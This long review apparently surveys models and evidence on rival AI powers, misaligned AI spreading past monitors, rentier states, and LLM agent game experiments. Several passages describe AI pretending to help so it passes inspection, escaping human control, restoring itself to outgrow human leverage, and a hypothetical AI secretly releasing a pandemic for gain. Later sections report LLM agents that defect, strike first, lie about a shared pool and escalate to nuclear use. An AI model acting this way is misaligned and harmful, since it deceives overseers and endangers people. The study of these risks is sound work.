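The models so far treat the AI as a single party. In practice, developers copy, modify and retire many versions, and some spread faster than others. Suppose a version spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned version leaves 20% to people and keeps 80%. A misaligned one leaves people nothing, but monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take everything they have. The misaligned version therefore keeps 50% on average, so it spreads more slowly than the aligned one and dies out.

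The result can change if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population. When 60% of the population is misaligned, only 40% of the monitors do their job, so the expected penalty falls from 50% to 20%, and misaligned and aligned versions keep the same amount. Misaligned versions still die out if they start below this 60% tipping point, but they take over if they start above it. If the penalty starts at 25% instead of 50%, the tipping point is 20%. If it starts below 20%, misaligned versions spread however rare they are at first.

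One flawed update to a widely used model could push a population past the tipping point at once, without a slow drift towards it. Monitors from outside the population avoid this problem because they don't become less effective as misaligned versions spread. Rival factions with differently built AI might be able to supply such monitors to one another, which would be an advantage of a balance of power.

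A few generous AI systems could not easily make up for the others. To provide people with 20% of all resources, a generous AI that controlled half of them would have to give away 40% of its income. Its rivals would reinvest everything and grow faster, and once its share fell to 30%, it would have to give away two-thirds. This makes generosity a public good among AI systems that care about people, because each would prefer that another gave the resources away. The same reasoning supports Critch's and Carlsmith's fears about competition, but it assumes that the systems that keep more resources will spread. In Mohseni's model, sanctions include customers abandoning a harmful product and developers retiring a harmful model, so ordinary commercial pressure could keep misaligned versions rare for as long as people could recognise them.

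### Alignment as insurance

Selection may sometimes favour AI that helps people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) group AI systems into families in their model. Members of a family share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. After a failure, people decide which systems to repair and fund, and a family that has been useful to them is more likely to recover. Helping people can therefore improve a family's long-term survival even though it is a slight disadvantage in normal times.

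Suppose a shared failure occurs in 5% of training cycles, and systems that help people produce 10% fewer successors. After a failure, people restore only helpful systems, and systems cannot recover any other way. A family that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. If each system would otherwise produce 1.5 successors in a normal cycle, and each restored system survives a failure as a single system, a family that always helps grows by about 33% per cycle on a compounded average. A family that helps half the time produces only 5% fewer successors in normal cycles, and half of its systems survive each failure. It grows by about 35% per cycle, so selection favours it.

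More generally, let *p* be the chance of a failure per cycle, *c* the cost of helping and *s* the accuracy with which people restore helpful systems and refuse others. Let *h* be the AI's ability to restore itself as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The fraction of the time that selection favours helping is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative. With *p* at 5% and *c* at 10%, it gives these results:

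| Accuracy of human choices | AI cannot restore itself | AI restores itself 10% as well as people do | AI restores itself 30% as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 41% | 22% |
| 90% | 38% | 26% | 3% |
| 80% | 18% | 3% | 0% |

Even an AI that depended completely on people would have no reason to help them if they restored every system regardless of its behaviour. Rewarding systems in normal times could encourage help more than repairing them after failures. If people picked out helpful systems with 90% accuracy, giving each system they picked extra resources worth 12.5% of its normal growth would make up for what systems give up by helping, and selection would favour those that always helped.

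The insurance loses its value if AI can protect itself. Families of AI systems may put resources into their own repair, and once that protects them more per unit of resources than helping people does, selection abruptly switches to favoring self-repair. Growth in the AI population alone can have the same effect. Suppose AI can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, and people have a fixed capacity for repairs. If the AI population grows sixfold, each system can expect only a sixth as much human help. Its ability to restore itself is then 60% of the help it can expect from people, and helping people is no longer worthwhile for it, even if people choose perfectly which systems to repair.

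People also have to keep choosing carefully, which takes time and money, while everyone benefits from better-behaved AI. In the example with no self-repair, suppose some people always choose correctly and the rest choose at random. If fewer than about 49% of people choose carefully, selection favours AI that doesn't help at all. The careful people then get no benefit from their effort, so more of them stop choosing carefully. Even above 49%, selection works against careful people if everyone benefits equally.

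In this part of the model, people inherit their habits, and more successful habits spread through population growth, which is slow and unrealistic. But free riding does not depend on inheritance. A customer who chooses the cheapest AI also leaves others to pay for safety. Governments could solve the problem by using taxes to fund inspections, but Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model omits such institutions.

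People may not survive even if AI is sometimes helpful. If unhelpful AI does as much harm as helpful AI does good, and AI's influence grows without limit, people survive in the long run only if AI helps more than half the time. No entry in the table is above 50%. Where AI could restore itself, the outcome sometimes depended on when failures happened to occur. The human population secured its long-term growth in 52% of 1,000 simulations that started from identical conditions but had failures at different times. Early failures helped because they slowed the AI's growth and gave people time to build up their own capacity. AI that could not restore itself at all could not drive people to extinction, because its own numbers collapsed as the human population fell.

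### How hard to punish

Mohseni's result on variants suggests that people should punish misaligned AI heavily. Lo and Zhao show how that could backfire when inspectors make mistakes. In their example, genuinely helping people reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Inspectors wrongly fail 10% of the AIs that genuinely help, but they always pass pretenders and never inspect escapees, so the punishment falls only on honest AIs.

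| Growth lost as a penalty | Unhelpful AI | Helpful AI | Pretending AI | Escaped AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

The figures show growth relative to an unpunished, unhelpful AI, with the most successful type in bold. Helpful AI does best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Above that, helpful AI loses so much through mistaken penalties that AI that only pretends to help does better. Reducing errors or making deception harder would widen the safe range, so better inspection is more valuable than harsher punishment.

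Good behaviour may also disappear once the penalties end. If helping reduces growth by 5% per cycle, people no longer reward it, and AI goes through 50 cycles in a human generation, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within that generation. Lo and Zhao regard their thresholds as theoretical conditions because nobody has good estimates of the parameters. Developers also choose which models to copy, and they could keep favouring helpful ones as long as they controlled the copying.

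### Whether people go on checking

All of these safeguards need people who can tell good AI work from bad. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. In the main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. Doing the task by hand is therefore worth 4.5 on average, minus the effort, while unchecked delegation is worth 3.1 and takes no effort. A worker who is poor at checking does the task by hand if the effort is less than 1.4, and otherwise delegates without checking.

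The employer has more at stake, gaining 14 from success and losing 12 from failure, and bears 30% of the worker's costs. As the worker's effort rises past 1.4, the task's value to the employer suddenly drops from about 7.1 to 4.9, even though the worker has not made a mistake or misjudged the AI. Delegation can benefit both sides if the worker is good at checking. If doing the task by hand costs 2.5 and the worker can catch 40% of the AI's errors at reasonable cost, the employer gets 7.3, compared with 6.8 before AI.

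In this example, the employer's loss would vanish if the AI became more accurate than the worker, but humans would not regain control. People would have even less reason to check an AI that succeeds 95% of the time, and the 5% of failures might include the cases in which it serves someone else's purposes.

The ability to check may also decline with disuse. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who gain skill by practising, lose it by delegating, and delegate more when AI outperforms them. If a person always delegates the same fraction of tasks, their skill settles at a single level. With the decay rate used in the paper's illustrations, someone who always delegates 10% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

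When people adjust how much they delegate, they settle into one of two stable outcomes: they become fully skilled and stop delegating, or they lose their skill and delegate everything. If a person's skill starts at 0.5, the same as the AI's, the dividing line is delegating one-third of tasks. Someone who starts at 30% will eventually work independently, and someone who starts at 40% will become dependent. If the AI's skill is 0.8, even a person who starts with the same skill must initially delegate less than 11% of tasks to avoid dependence. Better AI therefore makes dependence more likely, and harder to notice because the early performance gains last longer.

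Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to describe the general pattern of decline, not to predict real rates. They find that people who study the AI's answers keep some of their skill, although the low-skill outcome remains. Schools and employers can prevent the decline by requiring a fixed amount of unaided practice. In Mohseni's terms, a loss of human skill would make AI more independent even if the AI had not improved, because people would have less to offer it.

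Competing employers may not want to pay for workers to practice their skills or check AI output. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one companies face over automation. Careful users fall behind those who accept AI output unchecked, errors spread, and fewer people can find them. Hila expects a minority of careful users to persist in some places, and thinks institutions can change the incentives through audits, penalties and rules on disclosing AI use. The argument is mostly conceptual, but it explains why an individual's good habits may not survive without common rules.

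### AI that stays a tool, and work that stays human

Mohseni's conclusion depends on AI becoming independent. He accepts that this might never happen if the economy keeps creating tasks that only people can do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks people's interest in other people will give them a lasting advantage over AI. People might well keep preferring human nurses, teachers and musicians. But if the customers are other humans, these jobs mostly move resources among humans, and would not give people leverage over an AI that doesn't need their services.

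AI may also remain a tool with no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI systems to stay subservient, however intelligent they become, because humans set their goals. Mohseni replies that the model would then describe a bargain between the people who control AI and everyone else, with *α* representing how much the controllers care about the rest. The public's control over AI would depend on the goodwill of the controllers, whose own control would be secure.

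Human leaders are probably easier to satisfy than an AI with an open-ended goal, since nobody can enjoy a thousand times more food or comfort than a billionaire already has. The public would therefore need less goodwill from them. Rivalry between factions could increase the goodwill needed, because a leader who fears being overtaken can use any amount of land and energy for weapons and data centres. A stable peace between factions might therefore help ordinary people even if it gave them no formal power.

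### Whether AI would have a reason to harm people

An AI that no longer needs people may also have less reason to hurt them. In a discussion of legal rights for AI, *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues that harming humans becomes easier but less useful as they lose influence. Hunter-gatherers rarely interfere with anyone's plans today, so few people have a reason to attack them. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them. Barnett expects that AI would make the economy so much larger that people could secure something like a comfortable retirement even if AI did not share their values.

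A critic in the same discussion replied that indifferent AI systems could still profit from human deaths. In the critic's example, an AI has a contract with humans who manage their part badly, and it expects its wealth would double if a pandemic killed them. It might secretly release one despite a 40% chance of being caught. The critic added that a peaceful settlement could amount to extortion, with terms that would get worse for people as they had less to offer. Barnett answered that such an attack would be foolish while humans still controlled most of the physical world, and would matter less to AI later.

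Mohseni accepts Barnett's argument for cases in which AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. If bargaining failed in those cases, people would be as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni and Barnett disagree over whether AI would want the same land, energy and materials as people. If it did, people could suffer even if they posed no threat. Most of America's horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, though farmers had nothing against the animals. Unlike horses, people own property, but ownership protects them only while someone with power enforces it.

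## What history shows about balances of power and rulers who do not need their people

Formal models of AI rivalry use mostly assumed numbers because nobody has observed the situations they describe. The nearest real cases are state systems in which several powers checked one another, governments that split their own armed forces, and rulers who relied on oil revenue instead of taxing their people.

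### Balances between states

In the traditional view of international relations, when one state grows dangerously strong, the others arm or ally against it. The usual evidence comes from modern Europe, where coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere in eight case studies spanning more than two thousand years. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), covers ancient Greece, Rome, India and China as well as the Americas and East Asia.

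Wohlforth and colleagues found no general tendency towards balance. Some rivals kept one another in check for generations, but elsewhere one power came to dominate the rest, as Rome did around the Mediterranean. In China, several states fought for more than two centuries until one of them, Qin, conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BCE. The others had allied against Qin several times, but it broke up their alliances with bribes and separate deals.

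Whether a balance of power survived depended largely on whether conquerors could govern the territory they took and whether new powers could join from outside, as Russia and later the United States did in Europe. A state that could not absorb its conquests gained little strength from them. Both conditions are discouraging for a balance between AI powers, because AI could do much of the work of governing conquered territory, and no new power could arrive from outside a system that already covers the world.

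Eight systems are too few, and too unlike a random sample, to estimate the odds that a balance will fail. Empires also leave more records than failed attempts to build them, which may make domination look more common than it was. *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2009) disputed the study in the journal that had published it. A reviewer of four books on the subject concluded, in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, that the strong form of the theory was inconsistent with the evidence but that a weak form might be consistent with it, in which states feel pressure to respond to a rising power but their responses need not produce a balance.

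Nuclear weapons, which none of the ancient systems had, make conquest much more dangerous. Since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, nuclear states have fought each other only on a limited scale, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in Kashmir in 1999. This record is encouraging but short. If the risk of a full-scale nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since 1949 would still have been 46%.

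Nuclear weapons did not preserve the balance between the superpowers. The Soviet Union had more than 20,000 warheads when it broke up in 1991, leaving the United States without an equal. The warheads deterred an invasion, but they could not fix the Soviet economy or hold the republics together. An AI power with a secure nuclear force might likewise be safe from attack and still fall far behind. Deterrence also does not give people control over their government, as North Korea shows.

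### Rival forces inside one state

Many rulers fear their own officers more than foreign armies. A common precaution, which political scientists call counterbalancing, is to build up a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia as a counterweight to the regular army. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) studied counterbalancing using sixteen case studies and data on many countries' security forces over time. It made coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gave some soldiers a reason to resist, and less because it made it harder for plotters to coordinate across several forces.

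However, the regular army may resent its new rival. De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, warns that this resentment can provoke new coup attempts. Armed resistance can also turn a coup that might have ended in a day into a civil war. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed. If a presidential guard raises the chance of an attempt to 6% but lowers the success rate to 25%, the yearly risk of a successful coup falls from 2% to 1.5%, while the risk of a failed one rises from 2% to 4.5%. Whether the country is better off depends on how many failed coups lead to prolonged fighting.

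De Bruin's evidence qualifies the coalition models, in which a stronger group removes a weaker one without losses, because a weaker force can protect a government if it is willing to fight. It also gives some support to dividing control of military AI between separate systems, provided that one would resist if the other joined a coup. Two copies of the same model might both join. Counterbalancing protects whoever is in charge, whether an elected president or a dictator.

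### Oil and democracy

A rentier state gets much of its income from foreigners who pay for something that few of its own people work to produce, usually oil. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) sets out three ways such income might keep a government authoritarian. The government can tax people lightly and spend generously, so that they make fewer demands. It can pay for larger security forces. Or the economy can grow without the education and skilled jobs that helped people organise elsewhere.

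Ross tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He compared each score with oil exports as a share of the economy five years earlier, allowing for income, religion, region and the country's previous score. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports were about 45% of the economy, scored about 1.5 points lower because of it. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This difference fits the theory, because farming employs more people and pays less of its income to the state.

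The estimated damage was much greater in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, Ross's model predicted that its democracy score would fall within five years by 0.93 points if income per person had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. He noted that large oil discoveries had done no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

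Ross had less success explaining why oil had this effect. Democracy scores were higher where governments drew more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7%, and for military spending by 6%. Most of the effect remained unexplained. The test also had a serious weakness. Ross reported in a footnote that the effects of oil and minerals were no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time.

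Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tested whether resources prevent democracy by following countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. Comparing different countries can mislead, since a country may be both undemocratic and dependent on oil because of something older, such as a weak state that never developed other industries. They found no evidence that resources prevented democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight became less democratic as their resource income rose.

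Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that following oil states alone cannot reveal what oil did to them. Oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, but other states changed much more. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they calculated the yearly chance of a transition to democracy for countries with and without at least $100 of oil income per person:

| Period | Without oil | With oil |
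|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the rates in the last row, the chance of at least one transition over 22 years would be 56% without oil and 29% with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a wave of nationalisations. On their account, oil protects autocrats only when they receive the money. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies controlled most of the world's oil trade and kept much of the profit. According to one study they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

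Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause, and the effect they found is modest. They estimate that oil explains about 4.5% of the within-country variation in democracy scores among authoritarian oil producers since 1984.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil prolongs authoritarian rule. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, called the evidence that it does robust. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, found that the effect disappeared once they accounted for oil's influence on which territories became independent states. A small oil-rich monarchy may have survived as a country because foreign powers protected it, while larger neighbours absorbed similar monarchies without oil. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021) stresses that results vary a great deal between regions. Brooks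 and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier.

*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared 12 countries that had oil shocks with weighted averages of similar countries that had none. In most cases democracy suffered in the long run, but not where it had been strong beforehand. That exception is one of the more useful findings for AI. It suggests that oil may do more to keep autocrats in power than to create them.

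### Votes as a concession to threat

People without economic leverage might still be able to threaten revolt. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote to prevent revolution. Higher spending on the poor would have been a smaller concession, but the elite could have withdrawn it once the danger passed. The vote made the promise of redistribution credible because it let the poor defend their gains.

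An elite needs to share power when the threat of revolution is serious but rare. Suppose a revolution would give the poor benefits worth 6 a year, and they value each year at 90% of the one before, so revolution is worth 60 to them. The elite can pay them up to 10 in any year when they are able to revolt, but pays them nothing in other years. If they can revolt in one year out of ten on average, the payments are worth only 19, so they revolt. If they can revolt in six years out of ten, the payments are worth 64, so they accept them. A vote that secured them 7 every year would be worth 70 and would prevent a revolution in both cases. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, which had a strong and lasting labour movement, introduced welfare programmes before full democracy.

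In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) tested whether the threat of revolution led governments to extend the vote, using European data from 1820 to 1938. Unrest at home is a poor measure of that threat because reform can calm or encourage protesters. They therefore looked at revolutionary events in other countries, since news of these could alarm a government regardless of its own policies. Governments were more likely to extend the vote after such events. This supports the theory, but news of a revolution can also spread democratic ideas, so the test cannot fully separate the effect of fear from that of persuasion.

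If AI is about to remove people's ability to strike or revolt, the example gives them a reason to demand lasting institutions now instead of accepting a final payment of 10, since this is their last chance to get something worth 70. But this reasoning holds only if the elite cannot take the vote back. After federal troops stopped protecting Black citizens in the American South, white governments there took the vote from most of them. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904.

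Southern landowners still needed Black workers throughout this period, as they had under slavery. Being useful therefore gives people political power only if they can withhold their work without facing overwhelming force.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) extend the resource curse to AI. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their leaders' hold on power. A state that depends on taxes has a reason to build schools, roads and fair courts, since they make its citizens more productive. A state that gets its money from AI companies would lose that reason, even if parents still wanted schools with human teachers.

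The change should be visible in government accounts. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average developed country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest the curse will be taking hold when other governments begin to get similar shares of their revenue from AI companies.

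Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states know that their reserves or customers may run out, which gives them a reason to develop other industries. They also still need people to serve as soldiers and officials. AI would not run out and could do those jobs too. These differences are the weakest part of the analogy, and they make the oil evidence less relevant but no more reassuring. No oil state has ever been independent of its people in the way Drago and Laine fear.

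Oil states also treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

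Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats each ruler faced. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion, and an autocrat who fears revolt has a reason to build clinics and schools even if healthy citizens earn him nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a similar concession, except that the rulers in their account also extended the vote. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work with advanced AI, because a government could detect nearly every plot and use drones against any uprising. They also note that a ruler can withdraw welfare once people stop being dangerous.

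Norway is the standard counterexample. It has saved more than $1.7 trillion of its oil wealth, over $300,000 per person, and remains a democracy. Drago and Laine credit the strong institutions it had before it found oil. But Norway still gets about 70% of its state revenue from sources other than oil and needs its citizens' work. It shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall, which is easier than surviving when its people lose nearly all their economic leverage.

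*The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, its example of failure. One reader objected that the two countries differ in too many ways to prove that institutions made the difference. It can also be a mistake to blame a country's political problems on its resources. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll concluded from interviews and historical research that the political problems of Guyana, a new oil producer, did not come from oil.

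Ownership also complicates the analogy with oil. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to strengthen autocrats only in the 1970s, when governments took the profits from private companies. AI is still closer to oil before that change, since companies sell it and governments mostly collect ordinary taxes. A government that nationalised its AI companies, or taxed them heavily to give everyone an income, could bring its finances closer to Saudi Arabia's. Leaving the profits with the companies would avoid that danger but concentrate wealth in organisations that voters do not elect.

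Drago and Laine also argue that competition would discourage governments from supporting people, because a country that taxed AI to pay its citizens could fall behind one that did not. The disadvantage would be small if support were cheap, and AI could make it cheaper because, unlike oil, it could teach children and treat patients. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) accepts that AI could bring great abundance and freedom. He also argues that it could affect society differently from earlier automation because it performs cognitive tasks, spreads worldwide and matters to national security.

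The same reader of *The Intelligence Curse* found its scenario implausible because it seems to assume that AI will be able to do every job without becoming dangerous, and that a stable balance will then hold among a few owners with roughly equal systems. The history of state systems supports the reader's doubt about stability. Rulers who no longer needed their people would still have to deal with one another, and one of them might end up ruling everybody.

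### Factions made of people

Every faction in these studies consisted of human beings. Even the richest oil state needs people who are willing to arrest their neighbours. Many of the factions fell because their own people stopped obeying. Qin ruled a united China for only fifteen years. Conscripts began a rebellion in 209 BCE, and the dynasty had fallen by 206. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. The soldiers who resisted coups in De Bruin's cases made a similar choice.

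We therefore cannot estimate from history how long a conqueror or dictator could last if his army, police and civil service were machines that always obeyed him. Bostrom's worry that nobody outside a singleton could correct it would be more serious if nobody inside could disobey it either. History also has no precedent for machines that disobey for reasons of their own, because rebellious soldiers have always been people who needed food and a country to live in afterwards.

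The lack of historical precedent could also be good news. Human rulers die, change their minds and hide their intentions, and their successors may ignore what they signed. No past treaty had negotiators whose instructions a rival could inspect line by line, or officials who would carry out its terms unchanged for a century. If AI systems could reliably provide both, the kinds of promises that failed between earlier powers might hold.

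## Experiments with competing AI agents

Researchers cannot observe rival AI powers that have machine armies and officials, so some run small simulations. They give large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, the roles of traders, fishermen, companies or heads of state, explain the rules of a game and record the models' choices. A model playing such a role is called an agent. These experiments can test some of the formal models' assumptions, such as that AI systems show restraint when it benefits them, though nothing real is at stake.

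### Escaping a prisoner's dilemma

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the prisoner's dilemma with exactly Skyrms's payoffs and on three similar games. The models were told to maximise their own points. Recent models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step first. GPT-4o, released in 2024, cooperated in about half of its choices in most of the games.

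Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that make cooperation an equilibrium. They ran every combination of models three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens if users keep switching to whichever models score best.

| Added rule | Score with all six models equally common | Score after users switch |
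|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation: a new partner each round, whose record is visible | 23–32% | not calculated |
| Repetition: the same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator: a program with a published plan plays for anyone who lets it | 70% | 100% |
| Contract: players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% | 100% |

A simple contract can make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose a player who races while its rival holds back must give the rival 2 points. Racing against a cautious rival then earns 1 point instead of 3, and holding back against a racer earns 2 instead of 0.

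Contracts and mediators worked best, but both need someone to carry out what the players agreed, which the software did in the experiment. Rival states would have to create such an enforcer or rely on repeated dealings and reputation. Repetition worked fairly well between fixed partners, but cooperation fell by about half or more when partners changed, even though each agent could look up the other's record. This suggests that cooperation may be hard to sustain in a world with many factions.

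Critch, like Kulveit and colleagues, fears that competition eliminates restraint. In the last column, it did so only where restraint didn't improve a player's score. But the scores count only the players' points, so they don't measure harm to anyone outside the game.

### A third rival, a deadline or a chance to talk

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested whether war is more likely when there are more powers. In each round, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. The payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of racing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games under each of four conditions, for a total of 320 games.

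| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 42.5% |

Most of the rise in wars with a third agent may be simple arithmetic, since one attacker is enough to end the peace and each new agent is another possible attacker. If two agents each attack with an independent probability of 41%, 65% of games end in war. With three such agents, 79% do. This comparison is rough because the models differed greatly in how often they attacked. Greater fear may also have contributed, as the agents' private explanations shifted towards striking first.

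The standard explanation for the effect of a known final round is that no agent has a reason to hold back in that round, so none has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

The agents' messages can explain hardly any of the fall from 65% to 42.5%, because agents could read them only from the second round and nearly all the wars began in the first. The fall must come mostly from the prospect of talking or from the wording of the instructions. The game also leaves no room for retaliation, since the first attack ends it. It resembles a race for a disarming first strike more than a rivalry between states with protected nuclear forces.

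### Sharing a resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that much of the later work draws on. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. Together the agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it is lost. GovSim also includes pasture and river-pollution scenarios with the same arithmetic.

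Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, running each one five times per scenario for twelve simulated months. Most models never sustained the resource for the full year. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53% of its runs. Its success rate fell to 33% after a newcomer joined with instructions to care only about its own profit. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%.

Newer models do better in some versions of the problem. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of $120, and each may take up to $30 a round. Groups of GPT-5 agents sustained the pool in all five runs, as did groups of o3 and GPT-4o agents. Borah then made one agent a "king", who moves last and may take everything that remains. The GPT-5 groups failed to sustain the pool in all five of these runs, lasting about four rounds on average. Across eleven models, the proportion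 of runs in which the pool survived was 73% lower than in groups of equals, and 87% lower if the king could also lie about the size of the pool.

The king had little to gain by taking everything. If $60 remains, taking all of it earns the king 20 points, while leaving it earns each of the four players 15 points and lets the pool recover to $120. Failure to understand the game was not the problem either. In separate tests, o4-mini spotted every false announcement about the pool, yet its groups emptied the pool in every run with a lying king.

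The outcome also depended on the model and the rules. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash sustained the pool in every run with an honest king. When the last mover was a "boss" with the same $30 limit as everyone else, the GPT-5 groups survived every time. The limit therefore protected those groups, although several other models failed even with it. Borah's agents could not talk, punish or form alliances, so the experiment shows the effects of unequal power when weaker agents have no leverage.

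Punishment may not help much if agents must give up some of their own payoff to punish others. In the public goods games of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models built for step-by-step reasoning tended to opt out of such punishment and to free-ride more. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews several such experiments and concludes that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

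Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents sharing the GovSim lake make their own laws. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round to survive. The agents write laws as short programs and vote on them, and the laws that pass apply to all of them. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each in every condition. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the proportion of groups that finished without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, though this difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, lawmaking made almost no difference (0% versus 2.5%).

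Agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest, but these proposals passed only 1.6% of the time when the preview named the victim. To find out why, Rehm held repeated votes on versions of one law. It passed 8% of the time if the preview named someone who would be expelled immediately, and 55% if the expulsion would happen later. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap. AI negotiators might likewise be more willing to approve a treaty clause that will disarm somebody in the future than one that disarms a particular power now. However, the law ran automatically once passed in the simulation, while a real faction could refuse to comply.

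A shared reserve helped more. With 100 units in a common treasury, 27.5% of groups survived the shortage without starvation, and ten of those eleven groups kept all five members. A surplus may help where factions are competing for energy or chips and it could cover the shortfall, but it won't end a rivalry over who dominates.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

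In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76% of the games, a leader threatened a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Two of those wars happened only because the simulation imitated accidents by replacing a choice with a more extreme one.

The models hardly ever backed down. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time if nuclear weapons were used. This weakens the case for deterrence by sabotage, which works only if a threatened power stops what it is doing.

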